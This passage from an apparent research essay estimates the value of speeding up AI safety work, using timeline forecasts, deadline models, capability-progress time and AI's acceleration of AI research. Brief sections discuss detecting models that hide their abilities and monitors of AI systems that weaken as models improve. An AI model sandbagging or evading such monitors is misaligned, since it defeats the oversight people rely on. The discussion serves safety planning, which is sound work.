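The remaining disagreement is about how well lessons from weaker systems apply to the first dangerous one. They should apply better if each system is only slightly more capable than the last. If research speeds up but developers keep launching at the same intervals, the capability gaps between systems get larger, and developers learn less from each launch about the next system.

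The two views give very different values for a month of research. Suppose the 5 points of risk are spread equally over ten launches, three months apart, and a technique will arrive in the middle of the series. Finishing it a month sooner has a one-in-three chance of protecting one more launch, which carries half a point of risk. The month is therefore worth about 1,700 microdooms, and this value hardly depends on when the technique arrives.

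If all 5 points come from a single launch, and people know the dates as precisely as in the monitor example, a month of acceleration is worth about 5,500 microdooms for a technique expected on launch day and about 35 for one expected a year later.

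## Short timelines, long timelines and an uncertain deadline

People who agree on which event sets the deadline can still disagree by decades about when it will happen. In the whole-field example, adding a month of the field's work now (125 researcher-years) raises the chance of success by 0.27 percentage points if the deadline is two years away, but by 0.05 points if it is ten years away.

| Deadline | Gain from a month's work now (percentage points) | Microdooms | Gain from finishing a full month sooner (percentage points) |
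|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.36 | 180 | 0.43 |
| 2 years | 0.27 | 140 | 0.39 |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 70 | 0.34 |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 25 | 0.31 |
| 20 years | 0.008 | 4 | 0.29 |

The microdooms assume, as before, that having the technique on time removes 5 percentage points of risk.

The last column hardly changes with the deadline. Work done now loses so much of its value when the deadline is later only because a growing field shrinks an early lead. The case for favouring close deadlines is therefore strong for ordinary research but much weaker for work that keeps its lead, such as recruiting people who go on to recruit others.

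### How far apart the forecasts are

Some of the shortest current timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Kokotajlo. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means AI so good at research that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

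Three days later, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said this would take at least most of a decade. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Patel argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does, because developers mainly want to know whether a new method works and don't need a theory of why.

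Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In a debate with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil doubts that better AI systems could keep accelerating research for long without more computing power, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

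Larger panels expect AGI to take longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had a median of 2047.

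These forecasts differ partly because they describe different milestones. The institute's definition requires a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every occupation, and costs at most five times as much as they do. AI could automate AI research well before it meets that standard.

AI progress over the last 18 months favours the shorter timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. This record is a good reason to put less weight on 2050, especially as the expert survey predates METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.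 The record is weaker evidence about how long the remaining steps to full automation will take.

Forecasts have also moved quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that the three forecasters' timelines had hardly changed. At that point, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report later implied. The model was too confident, and it predicted the speedup too late.

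### Averaging over possible deadlines

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argued that when experts persistently disagree, people should spread their own probability over a wide range of dates, because a narrow forecast implies that many equally informed people are almost certainly wrong. Ord also noted that the experts' own forecasts are broader than their headline dates suggest. At the time, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year for top-expert AI, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then and a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years.

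Ord forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that has doubled the pace of science and technology. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval of three to 100 years. In an interview recorded in July (Wiblin, 2026), he gave the same median and called the arrival of such AI "the deadline for alignment".

To value a month's work under such a forecast, you multiply the gain at each possible deadline by the probability of that deadline and add up the results. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. A crude version of that forecast might look like this:

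| Deadline | Probability | Gain from a month's work now (percentage points) | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 20% | 0.21 | 0.043 |
| 8 years | 30% | 0.07 | 0.022 |
| 20 years | 50% | 0.008 | 0.004 |

The total is 0.069 points, or about 34 microdooms. Using only Ord's median, 12 years away, would give 0.034 points, half as much. The three-year deadline has a 20% probability but accounts for more than 60% of the value.

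People who disagree widely about dates can therefore place fairly similar values on a month's work. Suppose the deadline is either two or 14 years away. Someone who gives the earlier date a 20% chance, as Erdil does, should value a month's work now at 0.07 points. Someone who gives it a 50% chance should value the month at 0.15 points. Three-quarters of the first person's value comes from the early deadline, so the two might choose the same project.

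### Cotton-Barratt's model of early and late AI

Many techniques help whether the deadline is early or late, but some projects suit only one case. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt compared a "soon" case, in which the world first faces roughly human-level AI within 20 years, with a "later" case, in which that happens in 20 to 70 years. The value of an extra unit of work on either case is the probability that the case occurs times the chance that the extra unit solves the problem that case poses.

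As in the log-uniform model, the chance that an extra unit makes the difference is proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work the problem will have received by the time the world needs a solution. Cotton-Barratt also multiplied by n, the relevance of work done today, to allow for the nearsightedness that Ord described. The ratio of the two values is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

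Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates:

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, later to soon | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Extra work on early AI was therefore about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI, even though late AI seemed four to five times as likely.

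This assumes that today's work doesn't change how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's other version assumes that all growth comes from earlier work, so raising the total work on a problem by 1% today keeps it 1% higher for good. With logarithmic returns, that 1% adds the same chance of success whenever the deadline comes, so a distant deadline is no longer a disadvantage. The cheaper problem to boost is the one with less work behind it, because 1% of a small total takes less effort. The ratio becomes

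v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S),

where h is the work done so far. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late AI comes out about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two versions, and concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude. Work on late AI seemed useful mainly for attracting more people, while early AI probably deserved more attention than it was getting. Social pressure may discourage people from working on early AI, because if AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, someone who spends 20 years preparing for it will very probably look foolish afterwards, even if the decision was right.

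The inputs were very uncertain. Combining the lowest answers to the first three questions makes late AI eight times as valuable as early AI, while combining the highest makes early AI about 150 times as valuable as late AI. Cotton-Barratt left out differences in how uncertain people are about the two problems' difficulty, but these matter less. If one problem's difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and the other's spans three, the ratio changes by a factor of two.

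The dates and the inputs are both from 2015. "Soon" meant by 2035, and many forecasters now expect the decisive systems before then. If the two periods were equally likely and nothing else had changed, the ratios would be 15 and 3, and both versions would favour early AI. But other inputs have surely changed too. If early AI has by now received three times as much work as late AI, the growth version gives 0.33 instead of 3. The formulas are still useful, but the threefold advantage shouldn't be quoted as a current estimate.

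### Why researchers and funders get different answers

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) compares how much good a given effort would do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The comparison leaves aside how likely each scenario is.

Forethought estimates the value of work against AI takeover by multiplying the reduction in the probability of takeover by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Avoiding a takeover would be worth less if a handful of people might still end up controlling nearly all the world's resources.

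Two people estimated the value of averting a takeover by multiplying four probabilities: that humanity avoids extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other global catastrophes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that they don't later go wrong in working out or combining their values. One person gave 76%, 97%, 57% and 50% for 2027, and 80%, 96%, 65% and 55% for 2035. The products are 0.21 and 0.27, so averting a takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario. The other person's products were much lower, at 0.044 and 0.068, which makes averting a takeover worth 54% more in the 2035 scenario.

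The 2027 scenario loses value mainly because a sudden jump in AI abilities makes it easier for a small group to seize power. The main problem in 2045 is that authoritarian governments such as China's have more influence. The first estimator's published value for the 2045 scenario is 0.14, but the four probabilities behind it multiply to 0.16. Correcting this error lowers the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75% but doesn't change the order.

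Forethought calls the note rough, and the two people who made the estimates said they could have ranked the short scenario first on a different day, so I put little weight on the exact percentages. They also don't belong in a count of microdooms, which treats every averted catastrophe as equally valuable, but they matter to someone who cares about what happens after the catastrophe is averted.

Even at face value, a 54% bonus is small compared with the effect of field growth. In the whole-field example, a month's work now adds 0.36 points if the deadline is the end of 2027, about one year away, and 0.06 points if it is the end of 2035, about nine years away. The later deadline therefore gives about a sixth as much. A researcher who can do useful work immediately should favour the short scenario unless it is much less likely. Forethought reached the same conclusion for experienced people doing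 direct work. Being able to do useful work immediately matters more now than it did in January, because an 18-month project can no longer finish by the end of 2027.

Forethought doubts that funders could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on a short timeline, because new organisations and researchers take time to develop. Suppose a funder can pay for 1,250 researcher-years but can find only 125 researcher-years of useful work to fund before the end of 2027. If that is the deadline, funding this work adds 0.36 points. If the deadline is the end of 2035, the funder can use all the money and add 0.59 points. Slower progress might also give funders a long period in which they could pay for research by AI systems that are safe to use, without having to train people.

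Unspent money can also grow, as in Dickens's spending model. In the whole-field example, resources that grow by 25% a year would reduce risk equally in the 2027 and 2035 scenarios. With Forethought's 29–54% bonus, growth of 18–21% a year is enough. The forum version of the note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, cites estimates for effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work. The movement's membership grew by 10–20% a year between 2015 and 2020, and its committed funds grew by 24% a year between 2015 and 2021, excluding money from the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. On those figures, waiting could make sense for money but usually not for labour. However, a single funder's investments may grow much more slowly than the movement's total did.

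Forethought concluded that efforts to prevent AI takeover do the most good on timelines of two to ten years, with direct work most useful at the shorter end of that range and funding at the longer end. Efforts to improve the future in other ways probably do the most good on timelines longer than ten years, because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover and benefit from the improvement.

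### Ord's case for a portfolio

Ord wants governments and universities to prepare more for AI arriving early, when the world would be least ready. But Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk now plan mainly for an early date, rather than just hedging against one. If so, they may neglect projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or building an organisation.

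Such projects can grow very large. Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

Ord applies the argument to writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real impact. With a one-in-five chance of transformative AI by then, the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had without a deadline. Ord previously thought there wasn't enough time to write another book, and now considers that a mistake.

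The 80% figure is right if the book would do equal good at any date. But a month of ordinary research does much more good when the deadline is early. In the spread of deadlines based on Ord's forecast, the three-year deadline accounts for more than 60% of the value of ordinary work, and a project that produces nothing for five years misses it. To match research done now, the project has to produce about 2.7 times as much useful work by the later deadlines. Ord acknowledges that neglect makes early work more valuable, sometimes by more than being on time does. Ord still guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should keep it about half the time, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

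The hurdle is much higher under forecasts that put the deadline sooner. In March, Kokotajlo put a 28% chance on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on later dates. If those deadlines are one, four, eight and 20 years from now, a project that takes five years to produce results has to achieve 15 times as much as research done today. A few successful fields and organisations might manage that, but most books and doctorates probably wouldn't.

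A portfolio can also be balanced over several years without being balanced in each one. Suppose a two-year deadline and a ten-year deadline need completely different techniques, each with logarithmic returns. The best plan is to divide all the work available over the decade in proportion to the probabilities of the two deadlines. The field in the example will do 42,700 researcher-years of work in ten years, but only 3,600 of them before the early deadline. If the early deadline has a probability above about 8.5%, all the work of the first two years should go to the technique for that deadline. The technique for the late deadline will get all the work of the remaining eight years.

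This changes if some of the late technique's work can't wait. A doctoral student who starts in two years finishes two years later, and a movement that starts late has less time to grow. So the strongest reason to do long-term work now is that postponing it greatly reduces its value, not that the deadline is probably far away. Forethought similarly says that some work for long timelines has to begin early, but that work for short timelines also builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer.

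In the July interview, Ord rejected blanket advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two, and recommended that different people specialise in different horizons. This fits the arithmetic better than asking each researcher to split every week between preparing for AI that arrives early and AI that arrives late. A graduate student and an experienced engineer at an AI company can share a forecast and still make different choices.

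### Planning only for worlds where work can matter

Some people think they should plan only for the scenarios in which their work could make a difference. They argue that if AI arrives next year, nobody can do anything in time, so they should assume it arrives later. Others argue that if AI is 20 years away, a much larger field will solve the problem, so only the early scenarios need help now.

This is partly right, because a scenario in which every option leads to the same outcome can't affect which option is best, however likely that scenario is. That is why the optimist and the pessimist about alignment in the earlier example could value a month of research equally.

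The overall chance of success is a poor guide to whether work matters. In the whole-field example, the field has a 10% chance of finishing by a two-year deadline and a 43% chance by a ten-year one, yet a month's work now does more than five times as much good in the two-year case.

The two-year case could be hopeless if the technique needs far more work than the field can do in that time. If the requirement is between 20,000 and 5,000,000 researcher-years, the field can't reach even the lower limit for almost six years, and research aimed at earlier deadlines achieves nothing. But people rarely know that the requirement is this high, and merely suspecting it should reduce the weight they give the two-year case, not eliminate it. Someone who gives equal odds to that range and the original one should still value a month's work at 0.14 points for a two-year deadline and 0.05 for a ten-year one.

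People can also forget to weight a plan's benefits by the probability of the scenarios it depends on. Suppose a plan works only if AI is more than ten years away, developers will wait for safety techniques, and rival governments cooperate. If these conditions have independent probabilities of 40%, 50% and 30%, there is a 6% chance that all three hold. To match an alternative that works in every case, the plan would have to do about 17 times as much good when it works. Someone who wants their work to matter may find each assumption reasonable and overlook how unlikely the combination is.

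Ord also warns governments against choosing whichever credible timeline they find most convenient. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because an eruption is unlikely.

A plan can also do harm in the scenarios its planners set aside. Ord worries that people who expect AI very soon will compromise their principles to please whichever politicians or companies currently have power. Cotton-Barratt warned that confident talk of early AI could make it harder to get attention for later AI if the danger doesn't appear on schedule. Suppose a public campaign raises the chance of success by 0.2 points if the deadline is two years away, but lowers it by 0.1 points, through lost credibility, if the deadline is ten years away. The campaign is worth running only if the early deadline is more than one-third likely, but someone who considers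 only early AI would run it however unlikely that deadline was.

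## Measuring time in calendar months or in capability progress

Most forecasts give the time to a capability threshold in calendar years, but the threshold arrives when models become capable enough, however long that takes. When AI speeds up AI research, a month can bring much more progress than it used to. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main benchmark measure implies that Anthropic's models improved about as much over the past year as they used to in two. A team that had used the old pace to estimate that a threshold was a year away would have had about six months.

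*Capability-progress time* measures how far AI capabilities advance, in months of progress at a stated reference pace. If capabilities advance at c times that pace, each calendar month adds c months of progress.

### A threshold 12 months of progress away

Suppose models are 12 months of progress away from a dangerous threshold, and AI triples the pace of capabilities research after month 6. The first six calendar months bring six months of progress. The remaining six months of progress take only two calendar months, so models cross the threshold in month 8.

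A safety technique needs ten months of human work and has to be ready by month 8. At month 6, four months of work remain. Without help from AI, researchers finish in month 10, two calendar months late, when capabilities are six months of progress past the threshold. To finish on time, they need AI to at least double the pace of safety work from month 6.

More generally, let W be the months of safety work left when AI starts to help and P the months of progress left before the threshold. If AI multiplies the pace of safety work by s and the pace of capabilities by c, the technique takes another W/s calendar months and the threshold another P/c. The technique is on time if

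s/c ≥ W/P.

Here W/P is 4/6, so the speedup for safety work must be at least two-thirds of the speedup for capabilities research. If AI made capabilities research six times as fast, it would have to make safety work at least four times as fast.

Work done before the acceleration can make up for a lower s. If AI speeds up safety work by only 50%, the technique arrives 20 days late. One more month of human work before month 6 would bring the finish forward by only 20 days, but that is enough for the technique to arrive on time.

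The same reasoning applies when nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose each month of progress around the technique's expected finish has a 1% chance of containing the threshold. If AI triples the pace of capability progress, each calendar month has a 3% chance. If AI doesn't help safety research, saving a month of human work brings the technique forward by a calendar month and adds 3 percentage points to its chance of being on time. If AI also triples the pace of safety work, the same saving brings the technique forward by ten days and adds 1 point, the same as if AI had sped up neither. AI therefore multiplies the value of a month of human work by c/s.

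The basic deadline model works with either kind of month, as long as the speed-up and the probability density use the same kind. In this example, multiplying a speed-up in calendar months by a density per month of progress would give a result that is wrong by a factor of three.

### Effective compute, time horizons and the Epoch index

To use capability-progress time, you need a measure of capability and a past period that sets the reference pace.

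*Effective compute* is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with half the computing power doubles effective compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses it as the measure of overall capability. The ninefold yearly gain in the earlier example is growth of about 20% a month. But the current value of effective compute isn't public, because developers keep many of their algorithmic improvements secret. It also measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do, so two models with equal effective compute may have quite different abilities.

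METR's *time horizon* measures abilities more directly. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon has reached about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra and doubles every 3.6 months.

This measure has become less precise as models have improved, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, that interval spans 13 months of progress. Small choices in the analysis also matter more than they used to. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. *AI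 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents an update that added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or a little over four months of progress. The time horizon is therefore more useful for measuring how fast models are improving than for determining whether one has crossed a particular threshold.

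The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

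A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is 18 months of progress at the current doubling time. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. One weakness of the comparison is that Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from another index instead of using METR's measurements. But if Naam is right about growth, benchmark progress overstates progress toward any threshold that depends on real work, such as replacing a company's researchers.

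That other index is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A single score hides differences between subjects, such as Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra of 167 to 164 on software engineering. Newer models have since taken the top two places, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither did real tasks from Epoch's office to the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

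METR used Anthropic's internal version of this index for the estimate of two years' progress in one. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the recent trend as 29 points a year, so a gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points between two versions of a model amounts to three weeks of progress. At the earlier pace, the same gap would be worth between five and six weeks. A month of progress means little unless people also state the reference period:

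| Clock | Public value | One month at the earlier pace | One month at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute (illustrative growth) | None | 20% more | 44% more |
| METR time horizon | About a working week | 10% longer | 21% longer |
| Epoch index (growth from Anthropic's version) | 166 | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |

All three rows show the pace of progress roughly doubling, but they don't confirm one another because their earlier paces come from different periods. The seven-month doubling time for the time horizon, for example, comes from a different period than METR's baseline for Anthropic, which runs from March 2024 to October 2025.

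*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say how large an improvement is. Capability-progress time avoids part of this problem by comparing dates. If today's best model is as good as the old trend predicted for six months from now, progress is six months ahead, whatever units the benchmark uses. This comparison only requires a measure that ranks models correctly. But the most dangerous thresholds lie beyond any existing model, so reaching them requires extending the old trend, and the result then depends on the measure's scale.

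### Work that can't be hurried and work that can't start

People think, committees meet and trials run in calendar time. An 18-month trial takes 18 months at any pace of AI progress, but if capabilities advance three times as fast as usual, they will advance as far during the trial as they usually would in 54 months. For work like this, it is easiest to convert the threshold into a calendar date and compare that with the date the work will finish.

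Other work depends on models that don't exist yet. Nobody can fully test a method for catching a model that hides its abilities until some model can hide them well. When such work can start therefore depends on capability progress, though how long it takes may still depend on calendar time.

Suppose the first model suitable for the study appears three months of progress before the threshold, and the study takes two calendar months. At the reference pace, the researchers finish a month early. At triple pace, they have one calendar month and finish a month late. Building the tests and software in advance helps if it shortens the study to one month, but hiring more people to wait for the model doesn't help by itself.

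A deadline can also be a fixed calendar date. If a technique has to be ready for a vote in parliament or the end of a contract, faster AI progress doesn't bring that date closer. Any help that AI gives to safety research then gets the technique ready further ahead of the deadline.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The *progress multiplier* is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up research compared with people working alone. For capabilities research, the best public evidence is METR's study of Anthropic. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone accounts for a multiplier of 1.7.

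The study mainly covers tasks with clear answers. The much lower figure of 1.4 for models from all developers is hard to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The acceleration surprised many close observers. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

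People also disagree about whether the pace has changed permanently. Mowshowitz grants that the scores of public models alone could reflect a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that unlikely, but dprkay found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits those scores well.

The difference between a one-off jump and a faster pace matters more for distant thresholds. If a threshold is 12 months of progress away, a one-off jump of six months and a doubling of the pace both leave six calendar months. If it is 36 months away, the jump leaves 30 months and the doubled pace leaves 18.

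Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling what each researcher gets done. In Cotra's example, training compute and better algorithms normally contribute equally to progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, the pace of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.

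Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easiest improvements sooner, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

The amount of code merged is a poorer guide. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that if the code is as good as before, standard economic models imply that researchers get more than twice as much done. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

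Anthropic has also shared a graph of how the percentage of its research and development tasks at different levels of automation has changed over time. Lifland and colleagues extend that trend to project a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. But the share of tasks automated is not itself a multiplier on labour. If Claude took over a quarter of a fixed set of tasks and needed no human time, the same staff could finish a third more work, a labour uplift of 1.33. The actual uplift could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because supervision takes time.

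AI is also getting better at choosing what to try next. In an internal Anthropic experiment, Claude's choices at difficult points matched human researchers' judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### Whether safety research is harder to automate

Developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found an acceleration in AI capabilities mainly in programming and mathematics. Capabilities research usually gives clearer feedback than safety research does. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives two examples of safety work whose results are hard to check: forecasting the risks from future systems, and detecting deception, which requires knowing what a model believes and intends.

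Some recent tests support this worry. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first failure is more worrying because many safety researchers routinely design evaluations.

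Baig and colleagues directly tested models' judgement about safety research. They had Claude write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score them again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed clearly. Other researchers would choose the same proposal from a pair an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and almost all the models scored close enough to 50% that their choices might have been random.

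The gap may be smaller than it looks. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. The human researchers also found the task hard, agreeing only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. If experts can barely agree on which project is better, developers will have trouble training a model to choose well, and people will have trouble noticing when it does.

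*TASTE* covers only the choice between proposals, which is one part of research, so comparing this result with AI's rapid gains in coding and mathematics doesn't show that AI helps capabilities research far more. A fair comparison would have the same researchers do both kinds of project with and without AI, and nobody seems to have published one.

There are also good reasons to think safety research could keep up. Much of it is ordinary engineering, such as building monitors or searching for inputs that get past a classifier, and a computer can check many of the results. Capabilities researchers also face vague questions when they choose a new direction.

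The strongest reason is that some safety research may need less computing power than capabilities research. In Cotra's calculation, a tenfold labour uplift only roughly doubles the pace of capabilities research, because computing power also limits it. If safety research depends mostly on labour, so that its pace grows with labour to the power 0.8 instead of 0.5, a fourfold uplift would triple its pace. In the 12-month example, safety research needs two-thirds of the acceleration that capabilities research gets, so if capabilities research went twice as fast, a labour uplift of only about 1.4 would be enough for safety research to finish on time.

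The 0.8 is a guess, and it would be too high for projects that train large models or need scarce access to unreleased ones. But the example shows that AI can be much less useful to safety researchers than to capabilities researchers and still speed up both fields equally. The evidence so far suggests that the need for judgement will hold back safety research more than capabilities research, but it doesn't show that the overall multiplier for safety will be lower.

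### Techniques that lose value as models improve

A technique that works when it is finished may no longer work by the deadline. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, so a monitor that works on today's models may catch less on later ones.

This kind of ageing depends on capability progress rather than calendar time. Suppose a technique loses half its effect with every 12 months of progress, and the decisive moment comes 24 months of progress after the models it was built for. The technique would then prevent only a quarter of the risk it was meant to, whether that progress took two years or eight months. In the earlier example of a technique expected 12 months late, a month of acceleration would be worth about 130 microdooms instead of 520.

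Finishing such a technique sooner can protect more of the systems that come before the decisive moment, but it doesn't make the technique last longer. If the technique will stop working before that moment, researchers would do better to spend a month extending it to more capable models than finishing it sooner.

A team can also keep updating a monitor as capabilities advance. Suppose every six months of progress, measured at the reference pace, requires one month of updates. At that pace, updates take a sixth of the team's time. If capabilities advance three times as fast, updates take half of it, and at six times the pace they take all of it, leaving no time for new work. AI assistance can reduce this burden, but only if people can check that the updated monitor still works.

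## When risk falls gradually instead of at a threshold

The calculations so far have mostly treated a technique as either on time or late. Safety research may instead lower the risk a little each month, with no single date on which it succeeds.

Suppose that launching a dangerous system today would carry a catastrophe risk of R, and that each month of safety progress removes the same share of whatever risk is left. If the yearly rate of reduction is k, the risk after t years is R × exp(−kt). After one month it is R × exp(−k/12), so a month of progress before launch lowers the risk by

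R × (1 − exp(−k/12)).

If R is 20% and k is 0.1, a month of acceleration reduces risk by about 0.17 percentage points, or 1,700 microdooms. If k is 0.5, it reduces risk by about 0.8 points. Over a year, risk falls by 9.5% of its starting value when k is 0.1 and by 39% when k is 0.5. These percentages are lower than k because each reduction applies to a smaller remaining risk.

If the launch is years away, R has to be the risk that will remain by then. A faster rate can then make an extra month less valuable, because research will already have removed most of the risk:

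| k | Gain from one month, launch now (percentage points) | Gain from one month, launch in five years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| 1.0 | 1.60 | 0.01 |

A month here means a month of the whole field's progress, which takes 125 researcher-years in the whole-field example. If R is 20%, k is 0.1 and the launch happens now, one extra researcher-year therefore reduces catastrophe risk by about 13 microdooms.

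### Where the rate comes from

Nobody has measured k. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two states racing to build AGI, assumes that the chance of an aligned system rises toward certainty with more research time, with diminishing returns.

The whole-field example implies a low rate. If the deadline is ten years away, the field has a 57% chance of failing, and finishing a month sooner lowers that chance by 0.31 percentage points. This is about 0.5% of the 57%, which corresponds to a k of 0.06.

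Some recent models use a rate more than 15 times as high. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a 12-month pause in capability research, with safety work continuing, would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 75% figure comes from the AI Futures Project and applies to AI development at full speed, so the paper treats it as the upper end of a range.

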